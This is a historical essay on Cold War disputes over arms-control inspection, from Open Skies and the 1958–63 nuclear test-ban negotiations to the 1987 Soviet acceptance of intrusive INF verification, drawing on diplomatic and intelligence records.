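Khrushchev rejected the offer within hours, over drinks at the buffet. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, recorded the conversation in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) and described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. They would do nothing for disarmament, since arms would stay at their present level or even increase. Marshal Zhukov,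 the defence minister, agreed with him as a military man. Eisenhower replied that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev said that this was true in wartime.

Eisenhower meant to reassure the Soviets, but his remark showed why they were worried. Photographs that expose preparations for an attack can also be used to choose bombing targets. Both sides would have taken photographs, but the Soviet Union had more to lose because it already knew where most American bases were.

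The Open Skies proposal at Geneva would have had the rivals photograph each other's territory, with no third party involved. Moscow rejected it for the same reason it gave against international inspectors. It objected to foreigners collecting the information, whoever employed them.

The Soviet Union became more open to aerial inspection when the terms improved. In March 1956 it rejected an American proposal to test aerial inspection over a strip 300 miles long and 100 miles wide in each country. That November it said it would consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. In the spring of 1957 its delegate, Valerian Zorin, offered to open about 2.8 million square miles of eastern Soviet territory in exchange for a similar area of the western United States. The trade would have left the Soviet industrial heartland, in the European part of the country,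 closed to inspection.

### Disarm first, inspect afterwards

In September 1959 Khrushchev proposed at the United Nations that all states abolish their armed forces within four years, keeping only lightly armed police. The Soviet government's declaration of 18 September, reprinted in the Soviet document collection *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Progress Publishers, 1986), was partly propaganda, but it also contains the fullest Soviet argument of the decade on inspection.

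The overlap between civil and military atomic plants had led the American consultants of 1946 to propose international ownership. The Soviet government concluded from this overlap that controllers would need access to so many plants that they would exercise "a sort of foreign trusteeship" over much of the economy. It added that no state would admit inspectors to its military factories while states distrusted each other. Coe and Vaynman cite a passage from the same proposal in which the Soviet government described a contradiction between giving foreigners access and fearing that they would use what they learned before disarmament was complete.

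The Soviet solution was to match inspection to each stage of disarmament. In the first stage the five big powers would reduce their armies, the Soviet Union, the United States and China each to 1.7 million men. In the second they would disband the remaining forces and close their foreign bases. They would destroy nuclear weapons and missiles only in the third. An international control organ with staff from all regions would supervise the work and get free access everywhere once disarmament was complete, when states would "have nothing to hide from each other".

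This removes the transparency–security trade-off at the end of the process but not during the four years before. A state that cheated early could finish as the only one with nuclear weapons, and inspectors given free access only at the end might find its weapons too late.

The declaration also rejected the old suspicion that the Soviet Union proposed disarmament because it was weak, calling such talk "absurd". The country had then barely begun to deploy intercontinental missiles.

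### McCloy and Zorin, 1961

Kennedy appointed John McCloy to negotiate the principles of general disarmament with Zorin. In 1946 McCloy had wondered whether international control might open up Russia's closed society. On 20 September 1961 McCloy and Zorin published a joint statement, which the UN General Assembly unanimously welcomed in December. Under its terms, an international disarmament organisation within the UN framework would verify every step, and its inspectors would have access without veto to any place they needed to see.

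McCloy and Zorin had left a sentence out of their joint statement because they could not agree on it. In a letter the same day, McCloy wrote that inspectors should check the weapons that states kept as well as the ones they destroyed. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union supported control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments, which he said would become "legalized espionage".

Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 bombers and one side burns 50 in front of inspectors. The inspectors cannot tell whether it has 100 left or 300 unless they count the rest, which requires knowing where the aircraft are. The Americans needed that count to verify the limit, but the Soviet government regarded the number and location of its remaining weapons as its most important secrets.

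In 1962 American officials suggested revealing information about each country's weapons gradually by dividing its territory into zones. A state would declare the arms in each zone, and inspectors would check a few zones at each stage, chosen so that the state could not know in advance where to hide weapons. As the states disarmed, inspectors would gain access to more zones. The Soviet delegation did not accept the idea, which still meant letting foreigners count weapons that the Soviet Union expected to rely on.

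### What the Americans hoped to learn

The spying charge had a basis in American thinking. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957), Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, listed the goals of a first limited agreement, including reducing the risk of surprise attack and "a beginning of the opening up of the Soviet Union".

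In 1951 the CIA examined which side would learn more from a census of armed forces checked by inspectors. Its analysts, whose estimate is quoted in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article, expected each side to pick up collateral information about economic conditions, the quality of weapons, training and maintenance. They thought the United States would gain relatively more of this because the Soviet system was closed, but they expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" on atomic research. They recommended limiting the inspectors' freedom to protect American secrets, although this would also reduce what the United States learned. A 1954 CIA memorandum warned of a "grave danger" that Moscow would exploit any such system. American intelligence officers expected inspectors to collect intelligence, and they worried about Soviet inspectors in the same terms that Soviet leaders used about American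 ones.

Putting inspectors under an international flag would not necessarily have prevented spying. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the UN teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq was much weaker than the Soviet Union and had lost a war, so the case doesn't establish what Washington would have done inside the Soviet Union, but it does show that one member state can use an international inspectorate for its own purposes.

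### What aircraft and satellites found

Early in 1956 the United States released several hundred balloons carrying cameras to drift across Soviet territory without permission, and recovered only a few dozen. On 4 July the CIA first photographed the country from a U-2, an aircraft that flew higher than Soviet fighters could reach. Soviet radar operators tracked it, and Moscow protested within days. The photographs showed far fewer heavy bombers than American intelligence agencies' forecasts implied, and the agencies began to lower their estimates.

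The missile gap took longer to disprove. Eisenhower feared that a U-2 flight might provoke a war, so he allowed only about two dozen over four years. Each covered a narrow strip of a vast country, so the photographs could confirm a missile base but could not rule out others. The flights ended on 1 May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Khrushchev used the incident to break up a summit in Paris two weeks later. Eisenhower defended the flights as a response to Soviet secrecy and recalled that Moscow had turned down Open Skies.

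In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from a reconnaissance satellite, part of the secret Corona programme. That film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. On 21 September 1961, the day after Zorin wrote his letter to McCloy, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The United States had exposed Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength without any inspector entering the country.

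Washington did want the information Soviet leaders accused it of seeking, and spent heavily to get it. But it learned the most sensitive part, the number and location of Soviet missiles, by other means, so keeping inspectors out protected that secret for only a few years. Bluffing about its missile strength also hurt Moscow. The United States planned its bombers and missiles partly to counter the Soviet force it imagined, and Kennedy expanded the missile programme even after the missile gap turned out to favour the United States.

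Soviet diplomats at first objected to satellites as spying, much as they had objected to inspectors, and in 1962 they asked the United Nations to ban espionage from space. They dropped the demand in 1963, by which time the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites.

### Habit and bureaucratic interest

Soviet resistance to inspectors lasted until 1986–87, though it should have eased after 1961 if secrecy had protected only the number and location of weapons. Some of the delay has a military explanation, since satellites cannot see inside factories or examine warheads. Another reading is that officials kept secrets out of habit and because secrecy gave them power over other Soviet officials.

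The best evidence that Soviet secrecy also served domestic purposes comes from the behaviour of Soviet officials. During the SALT talks, according to American accounts, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked the American delegates not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of his own civilian colleagues. The Americans already knew these details, so he must have been keeping them from his own side. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister when Moscow finally accepted inspectors, wrote that resistance to them had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean waste and disorder that would have embarrassed the military leadership, rather than weak points that an enemy could attack.

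Both pieces of evidence come from later decades, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and less to fear from being observed. For the 1950s, the military explanation fits better. The Soviet Union offered to let the Americans photograph eastern Siberia, which a government acting from habit alone is unlikely to have done. In 1959 it also accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica, where it had no forces to expose. Coe and Vaynman cite this as evidence against the idea that it refused inspectors out of ideology or unfamiliarity. The military explanation is still partly inference, because few internal Soviet discussions from these years are available and most of the evidence consists of public statements, memoirs and American guesses.

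One of those guesses comes from a top-secret paper prepared for the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 and quoted in the same appendix. Its main explanation was that inspectors might supply targets for a first strike against Soviet forces. Its second was that Soviet leaders had a "fundamental objection" to any authority on their territory that they did not control and whose purpose was to limit what they could do. That objection applies more strongly to an international body with its own powers than to visiting American officers, who could report to Washington but could not give orders to anyone in the Soviet Union.

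## Why did neither side trust the United Nations or neutral states to verify a test ban?

The superpowers came closest to creating a joint inspectorate to monitor themselves when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Between October 1958 and January 1962, American, Soviet and British diplomats met 353 times in Geneva. For the first two years they drafted, article by article, the charter of an international organisation with staff, instruments and inspection teams in all three countries. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the conference records and interviews with American participants, describes the quarrels over who would run the organisation.

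Verifying a test ban would have required a secretive state to reveal less than verifying a limit on missiles. Nobody would have to count its weapons or learn where it kept them. Foreign staff would record tremors and sample the air, and would visit a site only after an event they could not explain. They might still learn secrets unrelated to testing, but the risk was smaller. The test-ban talks therefore help distinguish fear of what inspectors might see from distrust of whoever gave them their orders.

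### The experts' network

Alarm about fallout had pushed the governments into talks. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one crew member and making others seriously ill. On 1 July 1958 scientists from eight countries, four from each alliance, met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to work out whether a control system could detect secret tests. They agreed on a report seven weeks later.

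They recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships. Each land post would need about 30 specialists and some supporting staff. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the conference that the CIA declassified in 1993, gives these figures, as does *Geneva Report*, an August 1958 newspaper story in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive.

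Most tests were easy to detect. An explosion in the air produces sound waves and a radio pulse and scatters radioactive debris, and the sound of an explosion in the ocean can travel 10,000 kilometres through the water. A deep underground explosion may produce only a tremor, so the need to detect underground tests determined how many posts the system required.

In 1958 scientists accepted only one way to distinguish the tremor of an underground nuclear test from that of an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave lifts the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground drops first at some stations. One clear record of a drop ruled out a bomb. But when a tremor is weak, background noise hides the direction of the first movement. The experts wanted five stations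 to get a clear signal from each event, which for small explosions meant placing stations close together.

American physicists calculated that a system reliable down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, would need about 650 posts. Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 and thought that existing earthquake stations could fill the gaps. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports the Western objection that a technician at most stations could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires, so nobody could rely on stations run by the suspected country. Both sides settled on a British design for five kilotons. It would identify about 90 per cent of earthquakes of that size and leave 20 to 100 doubtful events a year, whose sites inspectors would have to visit.

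A visit might also fail to show whether a nuclear test had taken place. The debris of a deep test stays in a small volume of rock, so inspectors would look for fresh excavations and recently used mine shafts, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a sample.

Scoville counted three large Soviet concessions at the conference. The Soviet scientists agreed that aircraft could collect air samples over their country with foreign observers on board, that the country could host 15 to 20 posts, and that inspectors could visit suspicious sites. Many American delegates had arrived believing that Moscow wanted a weak system so it could keep testing in secret. Scoville left convinced that it did not, because the Soviet scientists had pressed for a system sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton tests. They objected most strongly to large numbers of foreign observers, flights and free access within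 the country.

The experts did not decide who would order an inspection. Western delegates wanted every unidentified event inspected, while Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### New data and big holes

The report relied on data from a single contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in September 1957. Further tests in Nevada in October 1958 suggested that explosions gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and therefore that many more earthquakes would resemble a bomb of a given size. On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American delegate, reported this to his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, soon told the Senate to expect 700 to 3,000 doubtful events of five kilotons or more each year. The experts had estimated 20 to 100.

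Tsarapkin accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. In private, American officials were less sure of the figures. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American scientists at the conference, told colleagues that the new data were better than the old but that further tests might change the calculations again.

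Late in 1959 the American physicists Hans Bethe and Albert Latter presented a way to hide a test. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would barely strain the surrounding rock, and Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. Soviet delegates asked why a government that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

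Much of the alarm was mistaken. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that close to zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China could be confused with a five-kiloton explosion, not the hundreds Romney had predicted. Nobody could have known this in 1959, when each upward revision of the estimate meant more foreigners visiting Soviet sites and gave Moscow another reason to want control over who sent them.

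### Who would work at the posts?

Under the first Western plan, each post would have had 32 technicians, none of them from the host country, plus eight communications staff and 21 supporting workers. The land posts alone would have employed about 10,000 people, more than twice as many as the whole UN Secretariat. The Soviet plan put about 30 local specialists at each post and added one or two foreign "controllers", who would seal the instruments, watch the removal of the records and countersign the reports. Tsarapkin said that the West and the Soviet Union would then control each other.

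The Western side argued that a Soviet technician who recorded a Soviet test could not be relied on to put the control organisation before his country. Tsarapkin answered that international staff were in practice mostly Western, and pointed to the secretariats of the main international bodies. In February 1959, according to Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva*, he said that his government would have no confidence in internationally staffed posts even in India, Sweden or Mexico.

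The two sides then moved closer together. In July 1959 the Western governments proposed that Soviet citizens should fill a third of the jobs at each post, Americans and Britons another third, and citizens of other countries the rest. In December Tsarapkin accepted this, provided that Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries shared the last third equally. The Western delegates refused to fix shares, arguing that alignments change and that the organisation's chief executive, the Administrator, should be trusted to recruit fairly. Tsarapkin replied that nothing would then stop the Administrator from recruiting the last third entirely in the West. In June 1960 the British offered to balance the "interests" of the two sides in these appointments, and by the end of the year the positions differed little except on the wording and the nationality of the head of each post.

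The two sides had nearly agreed to choose staff by allegiance. The Western plan originally assumed that an international civil servant could serve the organisation and no government. The formula of thirds instead relied on each side having its own people on the staff, which was close to Tsarapkin's original proposal.

### Who could send the inspectors?

A seven-member commission would direct the organisation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would have permanent seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other four. The Western formula gave three seats in all to the West, two to the Soviet side and two to uncommitted states. The Soviet formula gave three to each side and one to an uncommitted state.

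Each government wanted the proportion of neutral members that suited it. A majority of the seven members required four votes. Under the Western formula, the West needed one neutral vote to win and the Soviet side needed both. Under the Soviet formula, a single neutral state would have decided every contested vote, which the Western delegates thought too heavy a burden for any one country.

Soviet diplomats wanted a veto as well as votes. On 30 January 1959 they submitted a list of seven kinds of decision that would need the consent of all three nuclear powers, including sending an inspection team, acting on its findings, accusing a state of a violation and approving the budget. The Western delegates already accepted unanimity for amending the treaty and appointing the Administrator, but they would not accept a veto over inspections, which would have let a violator keep inspectors away from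 its own test.

Their alternative was to make inspections nearly automatic. If an event met certain technical criteria, a team would go, and a state that blocked it would break the treaty. Nobody would have had to trust a neutral judge, but the criteria were not good enough. In February 1960 Tsarapkin proposed allowing an inspection only within a small area around the calculated source, and none if the source seemed to lie more than 60 kilometres down. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. Seismologists who analysed the signals calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres and a position too far off for the inspection area to include the real site, so the Soviet rule would have let a nuclear test pass as an earthquake.

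By November 1959 Soviet negotiators had withdrawn, or offered to withdraw, most of their veto list. They gave up the veto over accusations once the Western side agreed that the organisation itself would not accuse anyone. They offered to give up the veto over inspections in return for a quota, a fixed number of visits that the other side could use each year. A quota needed no impartial decision about whether an event was suspicious. The conference also agreed that each government could withdraw from the treaty if it judged that others were not observing it.

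Even under the most ambitious draft, the international body would have gathered the evidence, while governments would have judged compliance and decided how to respond. The two sides adopted a preamble, seventeen articles and two annexes, and chose Vienna as the headquarters, but they had not agreed on the commission's composition or the number of inspections.

### Neutral inspectors in Korea

The Western delegates wanted an organisation that the other side could not obstruct. Jacobson and Stein trace this mainly to deadlocks in the UN Security Council, but the United States also had experience with a neutral inspectorate in Korea.

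The Korean armistice of July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in reinforcements or new kinds of weapon, and set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members. The Chinese and North Koreans chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, Soviet allies that qualified as neutral because they had sent no combat troops to the war. Jonsson, quoting the armistice terms, shows that the supervisory commission could inspect and investigate, but reported its findings to a joint military commission of the two sides, which passed them to their commanders. The supervisory commission had no authority to act on its findings, and because each side had chosen two members, it could always split evenly.

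American officials complained that inspection was one-sided. *Time* magazine wrote in 1956 that the teams had moved freely in the South, but that their Communist members blocked inspection in the North wherever violations occurred. North Korea had almost no air force when the fighting stopped. By June 1956 it reportedly had about 600 aircraft, 400 of them jets, on some 30 airstrips built or repaired since the armistice. According to Papers Past's *Arms Inspection In Korea*, the UN Command learned of them from radar and other intelligence, while the Swedish and Swiss inspectors were not allowed to see them.

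Several attempts at compromise failed. In 1955 the two sides cut the number of teams in each half of the country from five to three. That October the Swedes and Swiss proposed moving the remaining teams into the Demilitarized Zone between the armies. The Communist side refused, and the following January it offered to keep one team in each half. The Swedes and Swiss had little to bargain with. *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records the American view that their neutrality made them unlikely to pressure the Communists by threatening to leave. The North Koreans did not trust the Swedes and Swiss. Ivanov (1955), the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, reported that Nam Il, the North Korean foreign minister, was still unsure what the Swedish and Swiss governments wanted.

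Washington concluded that the commission should go and told its allies in early May 1956. The UN Command then ordered the teams out of South Korea. On 4 June it rejected a Communist offer to accept a temporary withdrawal in exchange for the right to send periodic teams later, as Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea* reported that day. The inspections ended that month, though the commission remained in the Demilitarized Zone with little to do.

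The American account omits that American commanders also wanted to bring newer weapons into South Korea. In June 1957 the UN Command announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the armistice clause against them. Korea was also not a fair test of neutral inspectors, since half of them belonged to one of the camps. Still, American officials saw there how easily an inspected state could stop an inspectorate whose members had to agree with each other, and how little a neutral government could do about it.

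### The Congo and the three administrators

Khrushchev's grievance was with the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, who directed the operation that sent UN troops to the newly independent Congo in July 1960. In September the Congolese president dismissed the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, whom Moscow was supplying with aircraft. The senior UN official there, an American named Andrew Cordier, closed the airports and the radio station, which hurt Lumumba more than his rivals. Within days the army took power and expelled the Soviet diplomats.

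Hammarskjöld came from neutral Sweden, and the Soviet Union had voted for his appointment, but the vote gave it no control over what he did in office. Later that month Khrushchev told the General Assembly that three secretaries should replace the secretary-general, one from the West, one from the Communist states and one from the neutrals. The proposal became known as the troika, after the Russian three-horse sled.

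In the spring of 1961 Soviet diplomats demanded that the test-ban organisation, too, be run by three administrators who would have to act unanimously. They had earlier accepted a single Administrator, probably from an uncommitted country, whose appointment would need their agreement. Time's *Russia* pointed out that the new arrangement would give Moscow a veto at every step. A Soviet administrator could have stopped both inspections and the daily running of the system. For the Americans, this threatened to repeat the Korean deadlock within the organisation's management.

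Khrushchev defended the demand in April 1961 by telling the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there might be neutral countries but there were no neutral men. He reasoned that a government could stay out of both alliances, but the person it lent to an international agency would have opinions and a background, and would have to take sides when a crisis forced a decision. The Congo crisis gave him a plausible example. He wanted all three sides to consent to every decision, and an inspectorate run that way could not investigate any of them without permission. When Kennedy met him in Vienna in June, hoping for some concession, Khrushchev called the demand a basic Soviet position and "not negotiable".

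The demand for three-sided management may also have been a way out of talks that Moscow no longer wanted. In April 1961 John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded that the Soviet negotiators meant to avoid an early agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. On 1 September the Soviet Union broke the three-year pause in testing with a series it had clearly been preparing for some time. Yet Soviet diplomats also pressed for the same arrangement at the United Nations and in the talks on Laos, so they had not invented it to wreck the test ban. Both explanations may be right. The Congo crisis made the objection sincere, and by 1961 Moscow had less reason to set it aside for the sake of a treaty.

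The American record on sincerity is also mixed. In January 1959 the United States stopped making a test ban conditional on other disarmament measures. Defence and atomic energy officials who disliked a ban put up little resistance. Jacobson and Stein suggest this was because they did not expect a treaty. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, argued that dropping the condition would make it easier to show the world that Moscow was the one refusing adequate control.

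On 28 November 1961 the Soviet government gave up on an international verification system and proposed an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, with each side using its own detection equipment. Underground tests would pause, without controls, until the powers agreed on general disarmament. In support, the Soviet government cited an offer that Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had made on 3 September in the hope of stopping the Soviet tests. They had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that would need no international inspection.

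### The eight-nation memorandum

The three-power conference broke up in January 1962, and test-ban talks moved to a new committee of eighteen nations in Geneva. Five members belonged to each alliance, and the other eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

In early April Kennedy and Macmillan warned that they would resume testing in the atmosphere unless Moscow accepted some international verification. They called such verification "of the very essence of mutual confidence" (Kennedy, *Joint Statement With the United Kingdom*). The eight countries then proposed their compromise, which included a commission of scientists and visits by invitation, before the first American test on 26 April.

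The dispute over the invitations sharpened as the talks went on. According to the United Nations record, Soviet delegates accused the West of turning the text into a plan for compulsory visits. The Western side replied that the safeguards added to the control system over four years of bargaining left no opening for espionage. The sponsors said they had meant only to offer new ideas, not a complete treaty. They had satisfied both sides by writing that a state "could invite" the commission, but this wording left open whether a state under suspicion could refuse.

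The Americans feared losing the argument in front of the neutrals. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, their delegation reported that it would be in a "difficult position" if the Soviet side produced a draft treaty that claimed to carry out the eight neutral countries' memorandum. Eleven days after that memorandum, *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, written for Kennedy's national security adviser, predicted that Moscow might add an international commission to its own proposal to win neutral opinion. Both governments cared more about winning the eight countries' approval than about having them act as judges.

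On 27 August the United States and Britain offered a comprehensive treaty that borrowed much from the memorandum. States would own and staff the seismic stations, apart from a few new international ones. An International Scientific Commission, with four Western members, four from the Soviet side and seven non-aligned, would set standards for the equipment. Each nuclear power would accept a yearly quota of on-site inspections. The non-aligned states then suggested that the whole commission choose which events to inspect. The Western governments, which had wanted the opposing nuclear power to choose, rejected the suggestion.

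The refusal shows that the West had limited faith in neutral judgement. Under a simple majority vote of the fifteen members, the West would have needed at least four non-aligned votes to inspect anything. Recent votes in the General Assembly had given it reason to doubt the non-aligned states. In the autumn of 1961, 71 states asked the nuclear powers to return to the pause in testing, and the Soviet bloc and the West both voted against. The Assembly also declared, over American and British opposition, that using nuclear weapons was a crime against mankind. Washington had come to like majority decisions in the early years of the United Nations, when it could usually count on a majority.

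The Soviet government also rejected the August draft. Even with a neutral majority on the commission, it would not accept obligatory on-site inspections, which it said the West could use for espionage.

### Counting visits and sealed boxes

Once most of the organisation had been removed, the remaining dispute was over how many inspections each side would allow on its soil every year. The United States had proposed about twenty in the Soviet Union in 1960, and by 1961 the Soviet Union was offering three. In letters after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy asked for eight to ten and Khrushchev offered two or three.

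By then American scientists expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size they had once set as a threshold. If inspectors chose among these at random, three visits would give them a 20 to 30 per cent chance of reaching any particular event, and eight visits roughly 53 to 80 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better, because they could pick the most suspicious events, and a state running a series of tests would have had to escape them repeatedly. Their chances would have been much worse with smaller explosions, since weak earthquakes are far more common. Either three or eight visits could deter some cheating, so the number each side named depended partly on politics. The Soviet negotiators said openly that political considerations should determine it. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where opponents were attacking any treaty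 that rested on a few visits.

In 1962, at one of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met privately, three Americans and three Russians suggested using sealed automatic seismographs to reduce the number of inspection visits. These "black boxes" would record tremors inside the host country without a resident foreign staff, which would end the quarrel over who should work at the posts. The Soviet government agreed to consider them, proposed three sites and said that international personnel could help to install them. The Americans thought that seven sites might be enough. The Soviet side wanted the boxes to replace inspections altogether, while the Americans regarded them as a supplement. The private talks on sites ended on 31 January 1963 with the Soviet government still offering three.

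The two sides disagreed over whether to have three stations or seven and three inspections or eight, which were small differences for governments that had once discussed an international staff of 10,000. The dispute lasted because a quota limited how often foreign inspectors could come but not what they might see. Moscow still feared spies and Washington still feared a secret underground test, and no choice of inspector would have removed either fear.

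### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without a pause in underground testing. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and, if necessary, settle for a partial one. The talks opened on 15 July. The Americans had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said their own seismologists were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. Within days the delegates had turned to the partial ban, and on 25 July they initialled a treaty of five short articles.

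The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans underground tests only if their debris crosses the testing state's border. It provides for no control posts, commission, administrator or inspections, and any party can withdraw on three months' notice. The governments assumed that national technical means would be enough, because aircraft, radio receivers and acoustic instruments outside a country could detect most tests in the environments the treaty covered. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the military's terms for supporting the treaty included an extensive programme of underground testing.

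Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. These tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958. By the late 1960s they could monitor explosions as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though the powers never built the network the experts had designed. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have performed about ten times better than the United States then required.

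## Would the United States have let inspectors into its own sites?

American officials seldom had to decide whether to open their own bases and factories to inspectors, because they expected the Soviet Union to reject inspection. From the Baruch Plan to the test-ban talks, American diplomats asked for inspectors and Soviet diplomats refused them, which made Moscow look like the only obstacle. The United States did have to decide in 1987, after the Soviet government had accepted intrusive inspection of missile plants, and again in 2001, when about fifty countries backed an inspection system for biological weapons, and it retreated both times.

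### The 1951 estimate

CIA analysts who studied a census of armed forces in 1951 thought the United States could gain more from it than the Soviet Union, which already knew a great deal about its more open rival. Their paper, *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, limited this forecast to the first stages, when the two sides would exchange basic figures. The analysts also wrote that Moscow would enter and carry out any such agreement in bad faith.

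The advantage would shrink as inspection went deeper. Once both sides had revealed their numbers, the Americans' remaining secrets would mostly be technical, such as research, manufacturing methods and the details of new weapons. They believed they led in these fields, so a Soviet engineer in an American aircraft factory could learn more about how to build a bomber than an American could in a Soviet one.

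The analysts therefore wanted inspectors to check the number, type and size of weapons, but to stay out of research and production and not examine technical specifications or performance. Both countries would release their least sensitive information first and carry out each step at the same time. The analysts admitted that these rules would be extremely hard to apply, because an inspector who came to count weapons might still see something the Americans meant to disclose later or never.

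The estimate was one agency's advice, written during the Korean War, and it did not oppose a census outright. But under its advice, inspectors would have had much less freedom than American diplomats asked for in public. For example, the principles McCloy and Zorin agreed on in 1961 would have let inspectors go anywhere they needed to, without a veto.

### Proposals made in the expectation of refusal

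In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and also disliked the freeze, which would have left it behind in numbers. Coe and Vaynman quote a senior American official who said afterwards that the inspections were "no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". American officials had noted that checking a ban on re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry its warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal how the warheads worked and how they got past defences. They decided that inspecting production plants was not in the American interest, but also that they could not judge Soviet compliance without more access.

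Coe and Vaynman also cite Rose Gottemoeller, who later negotiated New START for the United States and who found that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home. Washington was confident that Moscow would refuse, which would give the United States the "moral high ground".

The same disagreement divided the Reagan administration in March 1984, as it drafted a treaty on chemical weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that this would let any state that lodged a complaint enter sensitive American facilities unrelated to chemical weapons. They also argued that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept itself.

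### "Anytime, anywhere"

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered missiles with ranges between about 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II, deployed in West Germany from 1983, could reach the Soviet leadership in Moscow within minutes. Both used mobile launchers. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explained that satellites could count fixed silos, but mobile launchers could move often and at night and were far easier to hide. Verifying limits on these missiles therefore required inspectors.

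In the first round of talks, which broke off in late 1983, the Americans demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", meaning almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviets refused because they believed inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of their weapons.

The American demand for inspections kept growing because the people drafting it kept thinking of new ways the Soviets could cheat. In *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, a member of the American team recalls that someone would imagine a Soviet trick, someone else would propose an inspection measure to defeat it, and a third person would then find a way around the measure. Colonel Robert Linhard, who handled the treaty at the National Security Council, called this the "Fruit Loops problem" because the terms had become so broad that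 they would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

### The Soviet reversal of 1986–87

In the late summer of 1986 Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, began telling the military that the inspections Washington wanted were fairly harmless. At a Politburo meeting that August, Oleg Grinevsky, who handled European security talks, argued that inspecting conventional forces would let Soviet officers learn useful things about American ones. The CIA had seen the same advantage from the American side in 1951. Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, replied that foreign inspectors would find the Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganised and would "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and he left to discuss inspection with the Americans.

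That autumn Gorbachev's advisers considered inspections of missile factories while preparing for his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik. The summit failed, partly because Moscow insisted on settling several arms questions as one package. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises talks early in 1987 in which American visitors urged Akhromeev to take the issues one at a time. Gorbachev soon separated the intermediate-range missiles from the rest of the package. In April he proposed highly intrusive verification to George Shultz, the American secretary of state. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, said his government was going "even further than the United States". The Americans wanted inspectors at the gates of missile factories, but the Soviet Union offered to let them inside.

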